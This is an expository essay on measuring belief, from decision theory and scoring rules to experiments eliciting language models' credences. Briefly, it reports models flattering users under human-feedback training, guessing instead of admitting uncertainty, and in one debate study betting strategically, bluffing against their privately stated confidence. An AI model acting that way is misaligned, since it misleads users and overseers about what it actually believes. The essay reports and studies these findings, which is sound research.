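# Measuring belief in language models, and how it differs from measuring belief in people and ideal agents

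## How belief is measured in people and what a language model is

Measuring belief means finding out what a person takes to be true, and how firmly. Philosophers, statisticians and economists have worked on the problem for about a century, inferring beliefs from bets, choices, forecasts and answers to questions. More recently, computer scientists have tried to measure belief in large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A good measure would help them predict what a model will do and notice when its answers differ from what it internally represents as true. Whether models have beliefs at all is disputed. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) argue that this work has much in common with belief measurement in decision theory (the study of rational choice) and formal epistemology (the mathematical study of rational belief),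 but that the differences ought to change the methods. Judging that argument requires knowing how the classical methods work on people and what a language model is.

### Credence and the price of a bet

In ordinary talk, belief is all or nothing. Anna either believes that the bakery is open or she doesn't. Philosophers call this full belief. Often, though, she is only more or less sure. A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. No simple rule for turning credences into full beliefs is generally accepted. In a fair lottery with a thousand tickets and one winner, Anna's credence that any given ticket will lose is 0.999. If that were enough for full belief, she would believe of every ticket that it will lose, while being certain that one of them will win. Most methods therefore measure credence rather than full belief.

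Finding out a person's credence is called elicitation, and the traditional method is to offer a bet. If Anna has credence 0.7 that it will rain tomorrow, a ticket that pays one dollar if it rains should be worth 70 cents to her. In general, for someone with credence $p$ in a claim, the fair price of a ticket that pays $S$ if the claim is true is $pS$.

Asking a buyer what she would pay for a bet may not reveal her credence, because she has a reason to name a low price. Pawitan and Lee (2021), in *On rereading Savage*, compare the remedy to two greedy children dividing a cake, where one cuts and the other chooses. John has credence 0.25 in some event and names a price for a ticket that pays 100 dollars if it happens. Patrick then decides which of them buys and which sells. If John says 10 dollars, Patrick can make him sell at that price, and John will owe 100 dollars if the event happens.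 John is indifferent between buying and selling only at 25 dollars. The method assumes that John has a precise price in mind and no special dislike of being the seller.

Prices of this kind also test whether a set of credences is coherent, meaning that it agrees with the probability axioms and with logic. The axioms require that no credence is below 0, that a tautology has credence 1, and that if two propositions cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true equals the sum of their credences. Suppose that Anna has credence 0.7 in rain and 0.5 in no rain. She will pay 70 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains, and 50 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it doesn't. The two tickets cost her 1.20 dollars and exactly one will pay, so she is certain to lose 20 cents. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. If her credences added up to 0.8 instead,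 a bookmaker could buy both tickets from her for 80 cents and collect a dollar, and she would again lose 20 cents.

The example generalizes, because betting prices that break the axioms always allow a Dutch book. In 1955, Kemeny and Lehman separately proved that prices that obey the axioms do not, given suitable restrictions on the allowable bets. It is less clear what these results prove about rational belief, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* collects many objections. Anna can refuse to bet. If a bookmaker took the other side of every bet, she would be sure to gain, so one could equally argue that she ought to be incoherent. Someone who has to price a complicated mathematical statement may sensibly settle on 0.5, even though the statement, if true, is necessarily true and stronger versions of the axioms require a credence of 1.

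The argument also assumes that if Anna ought to pay one price for the first bet and another for the second, she ought to pay the sum for both. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) calls this the Package Principle. Anna might reject it once she sees that the two tickets together are worth exactly a dollar. But then she has put two different values on the same thing. Ramsey and de Finetti, who founded the betting approach, thought of incoherence as that sort of inconsistency, and the lost 20 cents is only a symptom of it.

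### Ramsey's method

The more serious problem is that the price a person will pay depends on more than belief. Suppose Anna will pay at most 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains. If she values every cent equally, her credence in rain is 0.6. But suppose she dislikes risk, the 60 cents is all she has, and she values money at the square root of its amount in dollars. Keeping the money is then worth $\sqrt{0.6}$, or about 0.77, and buying the ticket is worth her credence in rain times $\sqrt{1}$, so she breaks even at a credence of about 0.77. Her choice fits both credences, so we can't tell from it alone which one she has.

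The philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey proposed a way around the difficulty in "Truth and Probability", written in 1926. He proposed first measuring how much a person values things, without assuming anything about money, and then measuring their credence.

He begins by looking for a proposition that Anna doesn't care about in itself and that she thinks is as likely to be true as false. One candidate is that a certain coin will land heads. Anna prefers a weekend at the sea to one at home, so he offers her two gambles. The first gives her the sea if the coin lands heads and home if it lands tails, and the second swaps the prizes. If she is indifferent between the gambles, even though she prefers one prize to the other, her credence in heads must be one half.

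Ramsey can use the coin to build a scale of value. He assigns the sea a value of 1 and home a value of 0. If Anna values a dinner with friends the same as a coin gamble between the sea and home, the dinner gets 0.5. If she values a concert the same as a coin gamble between the sea and the dinner, the concert gets 0.75. More gambles of this kind can make the scale as fine as he likes.

Now any other credence is within reach. To find out how sure Anna is that Peru has more inhabitants than Chile, offer her the sea if it does and home if it doesn't, and look for something certain that she finds equally good. If that turns out to be the concert, her credence is 0.75. In general, if she is indifferent between $A$ for certain and a gamble that gives $B$ if $q$ is true and $C$ if it is false, then

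$$\text{credence in } q = \frac{u(A)-u(C)}{u(B)-u(C)},$$

where $u$ stands for the value, or utility, that she attaches to each. Risk aversion about money no longer distorts the result, because the scale already contains it. What the method does need is the neutral proposition at the start, and later philosophers have questioned whether people have such propositions. It also needs an Anna who compares gambles by weighing values with credences.

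Ramsey soon became less sure that he was measuring a psychological quantity. In a 1929 note, *Probability and Partial Belief*, he replaced that interpretation with one in which credence is a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximize expected utility.

### What Savage and Jeffrey proved

Expected utility is the average of the values of an act's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker who has credence 0.6 that it will rain. Staying dry but carrying an umbrella is worth 5 to her, getting wet is worth 0, and staying dry with free hands is worth 10. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has $0.6 \times 0 + 0.4 \times 10 = 4$, so she should take it. If the three values were instead 4, 2 and 8, their order would be the same,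 but leaving the umbrella would have the higher expected utility, 4.4 compared with 4.

A representation theorem reverses this calculation by showing that if someone's preferences meet certain axioms, then there are credences and utilities that describe those preferences. The statistician Leonard Savage proved the best-known one in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He distinguishes states of the world, which Anna is uncertain about, from outcomes, which she cares about. An act is a function that assigns an outcome to every state, and the theorem starts from her preferences among all such acts.

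Under his axioms, she can compare any two acts, and her preferences are never circular. If two acts give the same outcome in some states, those states do not affect her choice between the acts, which is the sure-thing principle. Pawitan and Lee illustrate it with a race of three horses. If Anna prefers 100 dollars on horse A to 100 dollars on horse B, she must keep that preference when both bets also pay 100 dollars if horse C wins. An outcome is as good to her in one state as in another. The size of a prize does not affect which event she prefers to bet on, so if she would rather win a car if it rains than if it snows, she would also rather win a cake if it rains. She is not indifferent to everything, and she can divide the states as finely as needed, for instance by imagining more coin tosses.

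From these axioms Savage derived a unique probability function $P$ and a utility function $u$, fixed except for its zero point and its unit, such that Anna always prefers the act $f$ with the higher

$$U(f)=\sum_i u(f(s_i))\,P(s_i).$$

The route to $P$ goes through comparisons. If Anna would rather stake a good prize on rain than on snow, Savage counts her as finding rain more likely. The first five axioms make these comparisons behave like an ordering by probability, and the sixth, about fine divisions, lets him put numbers on them. (With infinitely many outcomes he needs a seventh.)

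Savage's result derives numerical degrees of belief from preferences alone, but it requires strong assumptions. Anna must have preferences even among acts that no one could perform. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives the example of an act that leads to a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains. By Savage's definition, a person who cared about nothing would also have no credences, even if she were quite sure that it was raining.

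The requirement that outcomes be equally good in every state matters more in practice than it may seem to. Suppose Anna sells ice cream, so rain leaves her short of money and a dollar is worth twice as much to her on a wet day. If she pays 60 cents for the one-dollar ticket, she gains 40 cents when it rains, which counts double, and loses 60 cents when it doesn't. She breaks even at a credence of 3/7, or about 0.43. So a price of 60 cents could indicate a credence of 0.6, 0.77 or 0.43, depending on what the experimenter assumes about her values.

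Richard Jeffrey, a philosopher, did away with Savage's separate states, acts and outcomes. In his theory of 1965 Anna has credences and desires about propositions, and her own acts are just propositions that she can make true. How desirable a proposition $p$ is depends on the different ways $p_i$ in which it could come true:

$$Des(p)=\sum_i Des(p_i)\,P(p_i\mid p).$$

In Jeffrey's theory, the value of a walk to an agent is the average of the values of a wet walk and a dry walk, each weighted by its probability given that she goes. The theory doesn't need nonsensical acts or the assumption that acts don't affect the probabilities of states. Its central axiom is that a proposition covering two incompatible possibilities is never better than both or worse than both. Another axiom makes the agent's comparisons of probability consistent, and Jeffrey acknowledged, "The axiom is there because we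 need it".

Steele and Stefánsson (2020) point out in *Notes to Decision Theory* that preferences of Jeffrey's kind do not determine a single probability function. They add that two probability functions on a domain as rich as his must be identical if they rank all propositions in the same order of likelihood. Different functions that fit Anna's preferences must therefore rank some propositions differently, so even complete knowledge of her preferences can leave open which of two propositions she finds more likely. According to *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, extra conditions restore uniqueness, such as a utility scale without an upper or lower limit.

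Even where the numbers are unique, they may not be Anna's beliefs. The theorems show that she chooses as if she had certain credences, but a different psychology might produce the same choices. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argue that the theorems cannot characterize degrees of belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* takes the milder view that the expected-utility description is probably right about her beliefs because it best explains her choices. That seems fair for people, since there is plenty of independent evidence that they have beliefs and act on them. The argument is weaker for anything whose choices might have another explanation.

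Experimenters also observe only finitely many choices. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2023), in *Recovering Utility*, show that uniqueness in the theorem does not guarantee that estimates approach the right answer as the number of choices grows. They also prove that, within the standard model of expected utility, if the prizes are money and people prefer more of it, an experiment that recovers someone's preferences also recovers her beliefs and utilities.

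### Paying for forecasts

Economists and weather forecasters usually use a shorter method. They ask Anna for a probability and pay her according to how accurate it is. One such payment rule is based on a score that the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. If Anna reports a probability $x$ of rain, she gets $1-(1-x)^2$ dollars if it rains and $1-x^2$ dollars if it stays dry.

Suppose that her credence is 0.7. If she reports 0.7, she gets 0.91 dollars in case of rain and 0.51 otherwise, so that on average she expects $0.7 \times 0.91 + 0.3 \times 0.51 = 0.79$. If she exaggerates and reports 0.9, the two payments are 0.99 and 0.19, and the average is $0.7 \times 0.99 + 0.3 \times 0.19 = 0.75$. For any credence $p$ and any report $x$ the expected payment works out as

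$$p\,[1-(1-x)^2]+(1-p)\,[1-x^2]=1-p+p^2-(x-p)^2.$$

Only the last term depends on her report $x$. It is zero when $x=p$ and a loss otherwise, so her expected payment is highest only when she reports her true credence. A payment rule with this property is called a strictly proper scoring rule.

This payment gives Anna only a weak incentive to be precise. Her expected loss is the square of her misreport, so being off by 0.1 costs her an average of one cent on the dollar. The argument also assumes that she wants to maximize her average payment. If she is risk-averse, she will shade her reports toward 0.5, where she gets 75 cents whether or not it rains. Economists address this with the binarized scoring rule, which pays in chances of winning a fixed prize. Anyone who wants the best chance of the prize should then report truthfully, whatever her attitude to risk.

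### Interpreting a stranger

All of these methods assume that Anna and the experimenter understand each other's words. Donald Davidson's "Radical Interpretation" (1973) considers an interpreter who doesn't know the speaker's language and can observe only which sentences the speaker accepts, and in what circumstances. The speaker accepts a sentence because of what it means and what she believes, and the interpreter knows neither. Davidson proposes that the interpreter follow the principle of charity, which means assuming that the speaker is mostly right and mostly consistent by the interpreter's own standards. The interpreter works out meanings on that basis, then attributes a mistake to the speaker where a mistake is the better explanation.

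Davidson gives the example of a friend who sees a ketch sail past and calls it a handsome yawl. The two boats differ in the position of the smaller mast. Either the friend has misjudged where the mast is, or he uses the word "yawl" for ketches. If he has good eyesight and the boat is near, the interpreter does better to assume that he uses the word differently than that he has a false belief about the boat.

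In a 1974 article with the same title, David Lewis set a broader task, which was to work out from all the physical facts about a man named Karl what he believes, what he wants and what his words mean, all at once. Under Lewis's version of charity, the interpreter assigns Karl the beliefs that a reasonable person with his life history and evidence would have formed, including mistaken ones.

Charity is an assumption that interpreters make about a speaker without deriving it from the evidence. It is reasonable when the speaker is another human being, with the same senses and a similar upbringing. Herrmann and Levinstein note that language models share neither an evolutionary nor a cultural history with the people who interpret them, so interpreters lack common ground they otherwise rely on.

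### What goes wrong with people

Unlike Savage's agents, real people can give incoherent probability judgments. In an experiment published in 1983, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda, who is outspoken, studied philosophy and cares about discrimination. They then asked which is more probable, that Linda is a bank teller or that Linda is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. About 85 percent chose the second, which cannot be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Critics have replied that many readers take "bank teller" to mean one who is not a feminist, and the error does become much rarer when people are asked how many women out of a hundred fit each description. The error therefore depends partly on the wording, which makes it harder to measure people's credences by asking them.

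Wording affects choices too. In 1981 Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programs against a disease that threatens 600 lives. When told that one program would save 200 people for certain and the other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, 72 percent chose the certain option. Another group read about the same programs in terms of deaths, with 400 people certain to die under the first, and only 22 percent chose it. Different wordings of what is formally the same decision are called framings. A person whose choices depend on the framing has no single set of preferences that a representation theorem could apply to.

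Even with a clear wording, many people violate the sure-thing principle, as the economist Maurice Allais showed in the 1950s. Many people prefer 2,400 dollars for certain to a gamble with a 33 percent chance of 2,500, a 66 percent chance of 2,400 and a 1 percent chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 33 percent chance of 2,500 dollars to a 34 percent chance of 2,400. The second pair of options is the first with a 66 percent chance of 2,400 dollars removed from each. If the utility of nothing is zero, the first choice implies $0.34\,u(2400) > 0.33\,u(2500)$ and the second implies the reverse. These people are told the probabilities, so they are not confused about what is likely, but they don't choose in the way that would let an observer infer their credences.

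Payments meant to reward honest forecasts can lead people to misreport, as *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2022) showed in a laboratory experiment. The experimenters told students the chance that a red urn would be drawn rather than a blue one, for example 8 in 10, and then asked them for the chance of red, so the honest answer was to repeat the number. The students could win 8 dollars under the binarized version of Brier's rule, and the experimenters told all of them that an accurate report gave them the best chance of winning. In a group that could also see what each possible report would earn, 41.5 percent of the reports were false, against 21.7 percent in a group that did not see those figures.

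For chances other than 5 in 10 the gap was larger, with 52.8 percent false reports in the group with the figures against 20.3 percent in the group without them, and the errors in the group with the figures leaned toward the middle. Such errors are tempting because they can raise the chance of winning in one case while lowering it only slightly overall. A student who knows that the chance of red is 0.8 but reports 0.7 lowers her chance of winning by 5 percentage points if the urn is red and raises it by 15 if it is blue, for an overall loss of 1 point. One participant mostly reported 50 percent, explaining that this gave a 75 percent chance of the prize regardless of the urn. A calculator that worked out the overall chance of winning reduced false reports to 32.5 percent, so misunderstanding explains some of the false reports but not all of them.

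Distortions like these can change what a study finds. When Danz and colleagues reran an earlier experiment on gender and competition, men were more overconfident than women if participants did not see the payoffs, but the gap disappeared if they did. Payment can still help. Danz and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which strictly proper payments did better than improper ones, and both did better than no payment. In the more recent *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon compared two of the standard payment schemes with simple unpaid questions online and found that the theoretical advantage of the payments did not always produce better data.

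### What a transformer does

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes which text is likely to come next. Nearly all well-known language models are transformers, a type of neural network that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. The program first splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It converts each token into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. A large model has dozens of layers.

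Each layer has two steps. The first is attention, in which the vector for each token takes in information from the tokens before it. In Herrmann and Levinstein's example, "New Orleans is in", the vector for "Orleans" picks up information from "New", which distinguishes the American city from the French one. In the second step, a small network transforms each vector separately. The numbers the model computes along the way are its activations. Information moves only from earlier tokens to later ones and from lower layers to higher ones, until the last token's vector in the final layer contains whatever the model will use for its prediction.

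From that vector the model computes a score $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(\text{token } i)=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

After "New Orleans is in", a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a very low one. To write, the program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the computation again. The model's context is the text available to it in one conversation, including what it has written.

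The model gets its abilities from training, which adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how each layer transforms the vectors. In pretraining, the model is given the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the parameters to make the token that actually followed slightly more probable. The usual penalty is $-\log P$, where $P$ is the probability the model assigned to that token. This is a strictly proper scoring rule, which means that on average it is lowest only when the model's probabilities match how often each continuation occurs. Pretraining therefore pushes the model toward accurate forecasts of text, so if most writers repeat a popular error, the best forecast of the next word repeats it too.

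Post-training comes next and turns a predictor of text into an assistant. In the most familiar method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model writes several answers to the same question, people rate them, and training makes answers like the higher-rated ones more likely. A second model usually learns to imitate the ratings, so that people don't have to rate every answer. More recent post-training also rewards models for solving problems that a computer can check, and many models now write out long stretches of reasoning before they answer. Herrmann and Levinstein say that the ratings make models better at telling users what they want to hear. An answer to "How sure are you?" therefore reflects what raters liked as well as whatever the model may represent internally.

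Some critics conclude from this that language models have no beliefs. Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist, wrote in 2022 that a bare language model doesn't really know anything, because all it does at bottom is predict sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein answer that this confuses a system's goal with how it reaches that goal. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, and they sometimes keep track of the truth because it helps them do that. Keeping track of the truth might also help a model predict text. So language models could have beliefs, but whether any given model does remains an open question.

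### What an experimenter can do to a model

When a psychologist asks Anna the same question twice, Anna may remember her first answer, and that can influence her second. A language model starts every conversation in the same state, with no memory of earlier ones, so an experimenter can ask it a question a thousand times in separate conversations and know that none of the answers influenced the others. Some commercial products save notes about their users and insert them into later conversations, but an experimenter can leave these out.

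A researcher can also copy an instance, which is a model together with one particular context, and continue the copies in two ways that differ by a single word. Tversky and Kahneman had to give their two framings to different groups of people and compare percentages, but with a model she can give both framings to exact duplicates of the same subject.

A researcher who has a model's parameters can read every activation in every layer while the model processes a sentence. No brain scan gives nearly this much detail, although she may not know what the activations mean. She can also change a vector partway through the computation or delete part of the network, then watch how the output changes. This allows a test of cause and effect that can't be done with people. If some pattern of activations is the model's record that a sentence is true, changing the pattern should change what the model writes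 next. For many commercial models, only the developer has this access, and everyone else can only reset the conversation and ask again. Bets and Brier payments, however, depend on a subject who wants the payment, and a model cannot collect its winnings.

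## Bets and payments offered to a language model

Herrmann and Levinstein argue that neither bets nor Brier payments can measure a language model's beliefs. Even if a model had a bank account to receive its winnings, it is unclear whether it would care about money, or whether it has preferences at all.

A language model has no money to bet, but this may not matter much, since people can also answer questions about imaginary bets. Its lack of desire to win is a more serious problem, but an experimenter can try to make up for it by telling the model to act as if it wanted to win as much as possible. If the model follows that instruction and uses its own credence, its choices should reveal that credence, just as they would for a person who wanted to win as much as possible. Experimenters can test this by changing the stakes and checking whether the model's choices change by the calculated amount.

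### Bets with imaginary money

Pawitan and Holmes (2025), in *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, offered the traditional bet to three models from 2024. Each model answered 187 yes-or-no questions about causes and then had to name fair odds that its answer was correct. Under the rules in the prompt, a person could either bet at those odds or force the model to do so, as in the cake-cutting arrangement. GPT-4o offered odds of 1:1, which imply a credence of 0.5, for 55 percent of its answers, and for 81 percent when the prompt was shorter. Yet about two thirds of its answers were correct, and when asked for a confidence score instead, it gave 95 or more out of 100 for 40 percent of them.

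GPT-4-turbo never offered odds above even, while Mistral's model nearly always did, so the models seem to have interpreted "odds" differently. Pawitan and Holmes suspect that GPT-4o misunderstood the question, possibly because they had told it to be brief. These models are now two years old, and the experiment is better evidence about the format than about the models' beliefs.

A later experiment, reported in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025), left less room for confusion. The researchers took 366 open questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and recorded the probabilities that seven models gave each event. They recorded both stated probabilities, which the model writes as numbers, and token probabilities, which come from the model's preference for "T" or "F" as the next token. They then showed the model a market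 price, gave it an imaginary 100 dollars and told it which utility function to maximize.

In one version every dollar counted the same, so the best bet was all 100 dollars on whichever side was underpriced. In the other, utility was the logarithm of wealth. For someone with credence $p$ in an event whose price is $m$, with $p$ above $m$, the best bet is then the fraction

$$f=\frac{p-m}{1-m}$$

of her money. One question was whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least 100 billion dollars in 2027, and the price of Yes was 0.454. A model with a credence of 0.7 should therefore put about 45 dollars on Yes.

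The models often bet against their own probabilities. A model's bets matched the direction of its stated or token probabilities no more than 79 percent of the time in any condition, and the GPT models bet on the wrong side in a majority of cases. Under logarithmic utility, most models' bets were further from the best bets given their own probabilities than not betting would have been. Poor arithmetic doesn't explain this, because GPT-4o and both Gemini models placed exactly the right bet every time when Pal and colleagues offered them bets on a fair coin at a price of 0.25 or 0.75 for heads.

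Pal and colleagues conclude that the models' actions don't match their beliefs, but the bets may rest on a second estimate that differs from the first. The betting prompt told the model to begin by forming its own estimate, and it included a market price that the earlier question had not. Seeing the price can't fully explain the mismatch, since someone who moves partway toward a market price should still bet on the same side of it. But a new round of reasoning might produce a different number. The bets were fairly stable, with a correlation of 85 to 90 percent between the directions a model chose under the two utility functions. They could reflect a consistent opinion separate from the model's earlier estimate, or just a habit such as favoring Yes.

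Other experiments suggest that imaginary bets carry information about confidence, even if they are unreliable as prices. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), three models predicted whether other models would answer questions correctly, and staked a fictional currency on their predictions. Predictions backed by at least 40,000 coins were right about 99 percent of the time, compared with about 74 percent for those backed by fewer than 1,000. Betting didn't significantly improve accuracy, but the size of the bets separated safer predictions from riskier ones, which a yes or no alone can't do.

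The setting can also give a model other reasons to bet high or low. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), models placed public bets on winning a debate. These bets differed more from the confidence in the models' private reasoning than their confidence reports did in ordinary debates. Some of the models wrote in that reasoning that they were betting strategically, as people do when they bluff. An experimenter who wants to measure a model's credence would do better to hide its bets from the opponent.

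### Changing the stakes

If an instruction can replace a desire, a model should become more careful when mistakes become more expensive. Suppose that a correct answer earns one point, a wrong one costs $\lambda$ points and declining to answer earns nothing. Someone with credence $c$ in her answer expects $c-(1-c)\lambda$ points from giving it, so she should answer only if

$$c\ge\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

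She needs a credence of at least 0.5 when the penalty is 1, about 0.91 when it is 10, and about 0.99 when it is 100.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, put penalties for wrong answers from 0.1 to 100 in their prompts and found that models still answered almost every question. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, GPT-5-mini stated an average confidence of 0.67 when the penalty was 10 or more, so it should have declined most of them. Only about a quarter of its decisions matched what the penalty and its stated confidence implied. On a scale that adjusts for the size of the penalty and gives zero for always declining, it averaged −0.54. A simple program that decided from the penalty and the model's stated confidence would have raised that to −0.09. Telling models to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made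 almost no difference.

Stated confidence also stayed nearly the same as the penalties rose. This is a good sign for measurement, because the penalty for a wrong answer shouldn't affect how likely the answer is to be right. The choices about whether to answer should have changed as the penalties rose, but they barely did. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some internal probability might fit these choices better than the stated one does. But when a model answers almost regardless of the penalty, an observer can infer very little about such a probability from its choices.

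Training may have taught models to behave this way. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares models to students who guess on a hard exam, and argues that training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. It proposes stating the scoring rule in the question. Declining earns $t$ points, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, so the model should answer only if its credence is above $t$.

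Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested this rule on four families of small open models at several stages of their training. With $t$ at 0.75, the models declined 20 percent of the questions on average. When Moon added an instruction to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain", this rose to 91 percent. The increase is weak evidence of caution, because with the instruction in place, raising $t$ from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Without the instruction, the models declined slightly less often at the higher threshold. Some models declined a question at one threshold and answered it at a higher one, which a fixed credence cannot explain.

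The models might have had no usable credence to compare with the threshold, so Moon gave them a candidate answer, the probability that it was correct and the threshold in the prompt, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. They scored 0.04 on average, on a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold. So at least part of the problem was in applying the rule.

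Larger models do better. According to Moon, four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested declined to answer more often as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 they still scored worse than they would have by declining every question. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that stated confidence helped predict which questions each of four models declined, even after allowing for a separate measure of confidence. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), which uses bets as one of several framings, finds far fewer mismatches between stated probabilities and bets in the most capable models.

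A payoff that a model is told to pursue can therefore partly substitute for one it wants, and may do so more fully as models improve. It is still a weak basis for a scoring rule. A model that hardly reacts when the penalty for a wrong answer rises from 0.1 to 100 is unlikely to correct a small misreport that loses it only about a cent on the dollar under Brier's rule.

### Training as payment

Training affects a model much as payment affects a person, whether or not the model wants anything. The logarithmic loss used in pretraining is a strictly proper scoring rule, but it scores predictions of the next token, so pretraining does not amount to eliciting the model's beliefs about other events.

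Suppose that in the training text the words "The capital of Australia is" are followed by "Sydney" 60 times out of 100 and by "Canberra" 40 times. (The numbers are invented, and the capital is Canberra.) If the model gives "Sydney" the probability $q$ and "Canberra" the rest, its average loss is

$$-0.6\ln q-0.4\ln(1-q).$$

At $q=0.6$ the loss is 0.67, the lowest possible. A model that gave "Canberra" 99 percent, as a well-informed person might if asked about the capital, would have a loss of 2.77, and pretraining would push it back toward the wrong answer. The scoring rule works as intended here, because it rewards an honest forecast of the text, and the text will probably say "Sydney".

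A real model has more context than those five words, and its probabilities depend on who seems to be writing. For example, "Canberra" may be far more likely after the opening of an encyclopedia article.

Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, gives a small mathematical model of this. Two authors write the same amount, and one always asserts a certain claim while the other always denies it. Suppose the first author wrote 80 percent of the formal passages and the second wrote 80 percent of the casual ones. A language model with the lowest possible loss gives the claim a probability of 0.8 in formal text and 0.2 in casual text. If both numbers were prices for the same bet, a bookmaker could buy a one-dollar ticket at 20 cents, sell one at 80 cents and keep 60 cents whether or not the claim is true. More data wouldn't help, because the language model's loss is already as low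 as it can be. Dragonevskiy accepts that style is evidence about the author, but it isn't evidence about the claim when a user happens to ask in a formal tone.

### Rewarding stated confidence

Reinforcement learning can score something closer to truth. In the usual training for reasoning problems, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, so a lucky guess earns as much as knowledge. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence $q$ along with its answer and subtracted a Brier penalty from the reward:

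$$R=a-(q-a)^2,$$

where $a$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being correct, the expected reward works out as

$$p^2-(q-p)^2.$$

Whatever answer the model gives, it does best to state a confidence of $q=p$. Its average reward is then $p^2$, so it also does best to choose the answer most likely to be correct. An answer with a 70 percent chance of being correct earns 0.49 on average, and one with a 10 percent chance earns 0.01.

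The reward needs its correctness term. With the Brier penalty alone, a model could give an answer that is certain to be wrong, state a confidence of zero and receive no penalty. Replacing the Brier penalty with logarithmic loss would bring this problem back, even with the correctness term. A model with a 50 percent chance of being right and a stated confidence of 0.5 would have an expected reward of $0.5+\ln 0.5$, or about −0.19, while nonsense with a stated confidence of zero would receive exactly 0. Damani and colleagues prove that their result holds for other proper scoring rules if the possible penalties are bounded.

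They trained a model with 7 billion parameters on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that it would often be unsure. The model answered 63.0 percent of questions correctly after ordinary training and 62.1 percent after training with the new reward. The average gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy, known as the expected calibration error, was 0.37 after ordinary training, as one would expect from a model that is right 63 percent of the time and always claims certainty. The new reward reduced the gap to 0.03. *RL-ARC* (2026) also trains models with a reward for correctness minus a Brier score.

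It is less clear that the training uncovers something the model already believed. Anna has a credence before she is offered a Brier payment, and the payment gives her a reason to report it. The model in this experiment produces many answers with confidence figures, and training makes the better-rewarded combinations more likely, without the model studying the formula or deciding to be honest. The proof shows which reports training favors, and it would apply equally to a system that had no credences when training began. It also covers only claims that the model's own answer is correct.

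A comparison in the same experiment shows that calibration proves little by itself. Damani and colleagues trained a second network only to predict whether the conventionally trained model's answers were right. This second network had a calibration error of 0.07, nearly as low as the new method's, although it had no part in producing the answers. They also tried a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations, on the final layer of the conventionally trained model, but it could hardly distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If the model represented its own uncertainty before the new training, that information wasn't in an easily readable form in the final layer.

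However, the model probably learned more than how to fit its confidence reports to one kind of question, because the training also helped on unfamiliar ones. On six other sets of questions, the new method's calibration error was 0.21, compared with 0.40 for the untrained model and 0.46 after ordinary training. It gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one about 68 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for the second network. Perhaps the training partly taught the model to put into numbers a sense of difficulty it already had, though an error of 0.21 is still large.

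### Tests without correct answers

Both kinds of training need someone to supply the right token or answer, but the tests that Andrews (2026) proposes in *Revealed Rationality* don't. Since nobody can collect all the preferences that Savage's theorem requires, Andrews uses theorems about finite sets of answers. Each gives a condition that the answers meet if and only if some probabilities, some utilities or both would explain them. If a model's answers meet the condition, the model has passed every test of that kind of rationality that those answers allow.

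The first theorem is de Finetti's, about Dutch books. An experimenter asks for the probabilities $p_i$ of several events $E_i$ and treats them as prices. A computer then looks for stakes $b_i$, positive for buying and negative for selling, that guarantee the largest profit:

$$L=\max_{\sum|b_i|\le 1}\;\min_{\omega}\;\sum_i b_i\,(E_i(\omega)-p_i).$$

Here $\omega$ runs over the possible outcomes, and $E_i(\omega)$ is 1 if the event happens in that outcome and 0 otherwise. $L$ is zero exactly when the probabilities are coherent. Computing $L$ requires only the prices the model states, so the model doesn't need to have desires or receive anything.

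In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) ran this test on forecasts of stock returns. In one case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 that a stock would fall by up to one standard deviation, 0.3833 that it would rise by less than one, and 0.8167 that it would do one or the other. The first two add up to only 0.7833. A bettor who buys a third of a ticket on each of those two events and sells a third of a ticket on the combined one gains about 1.1 cents per dollar staked, whatever the stock does. Across 15 models, the average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 to 19.9 cents per dollar.

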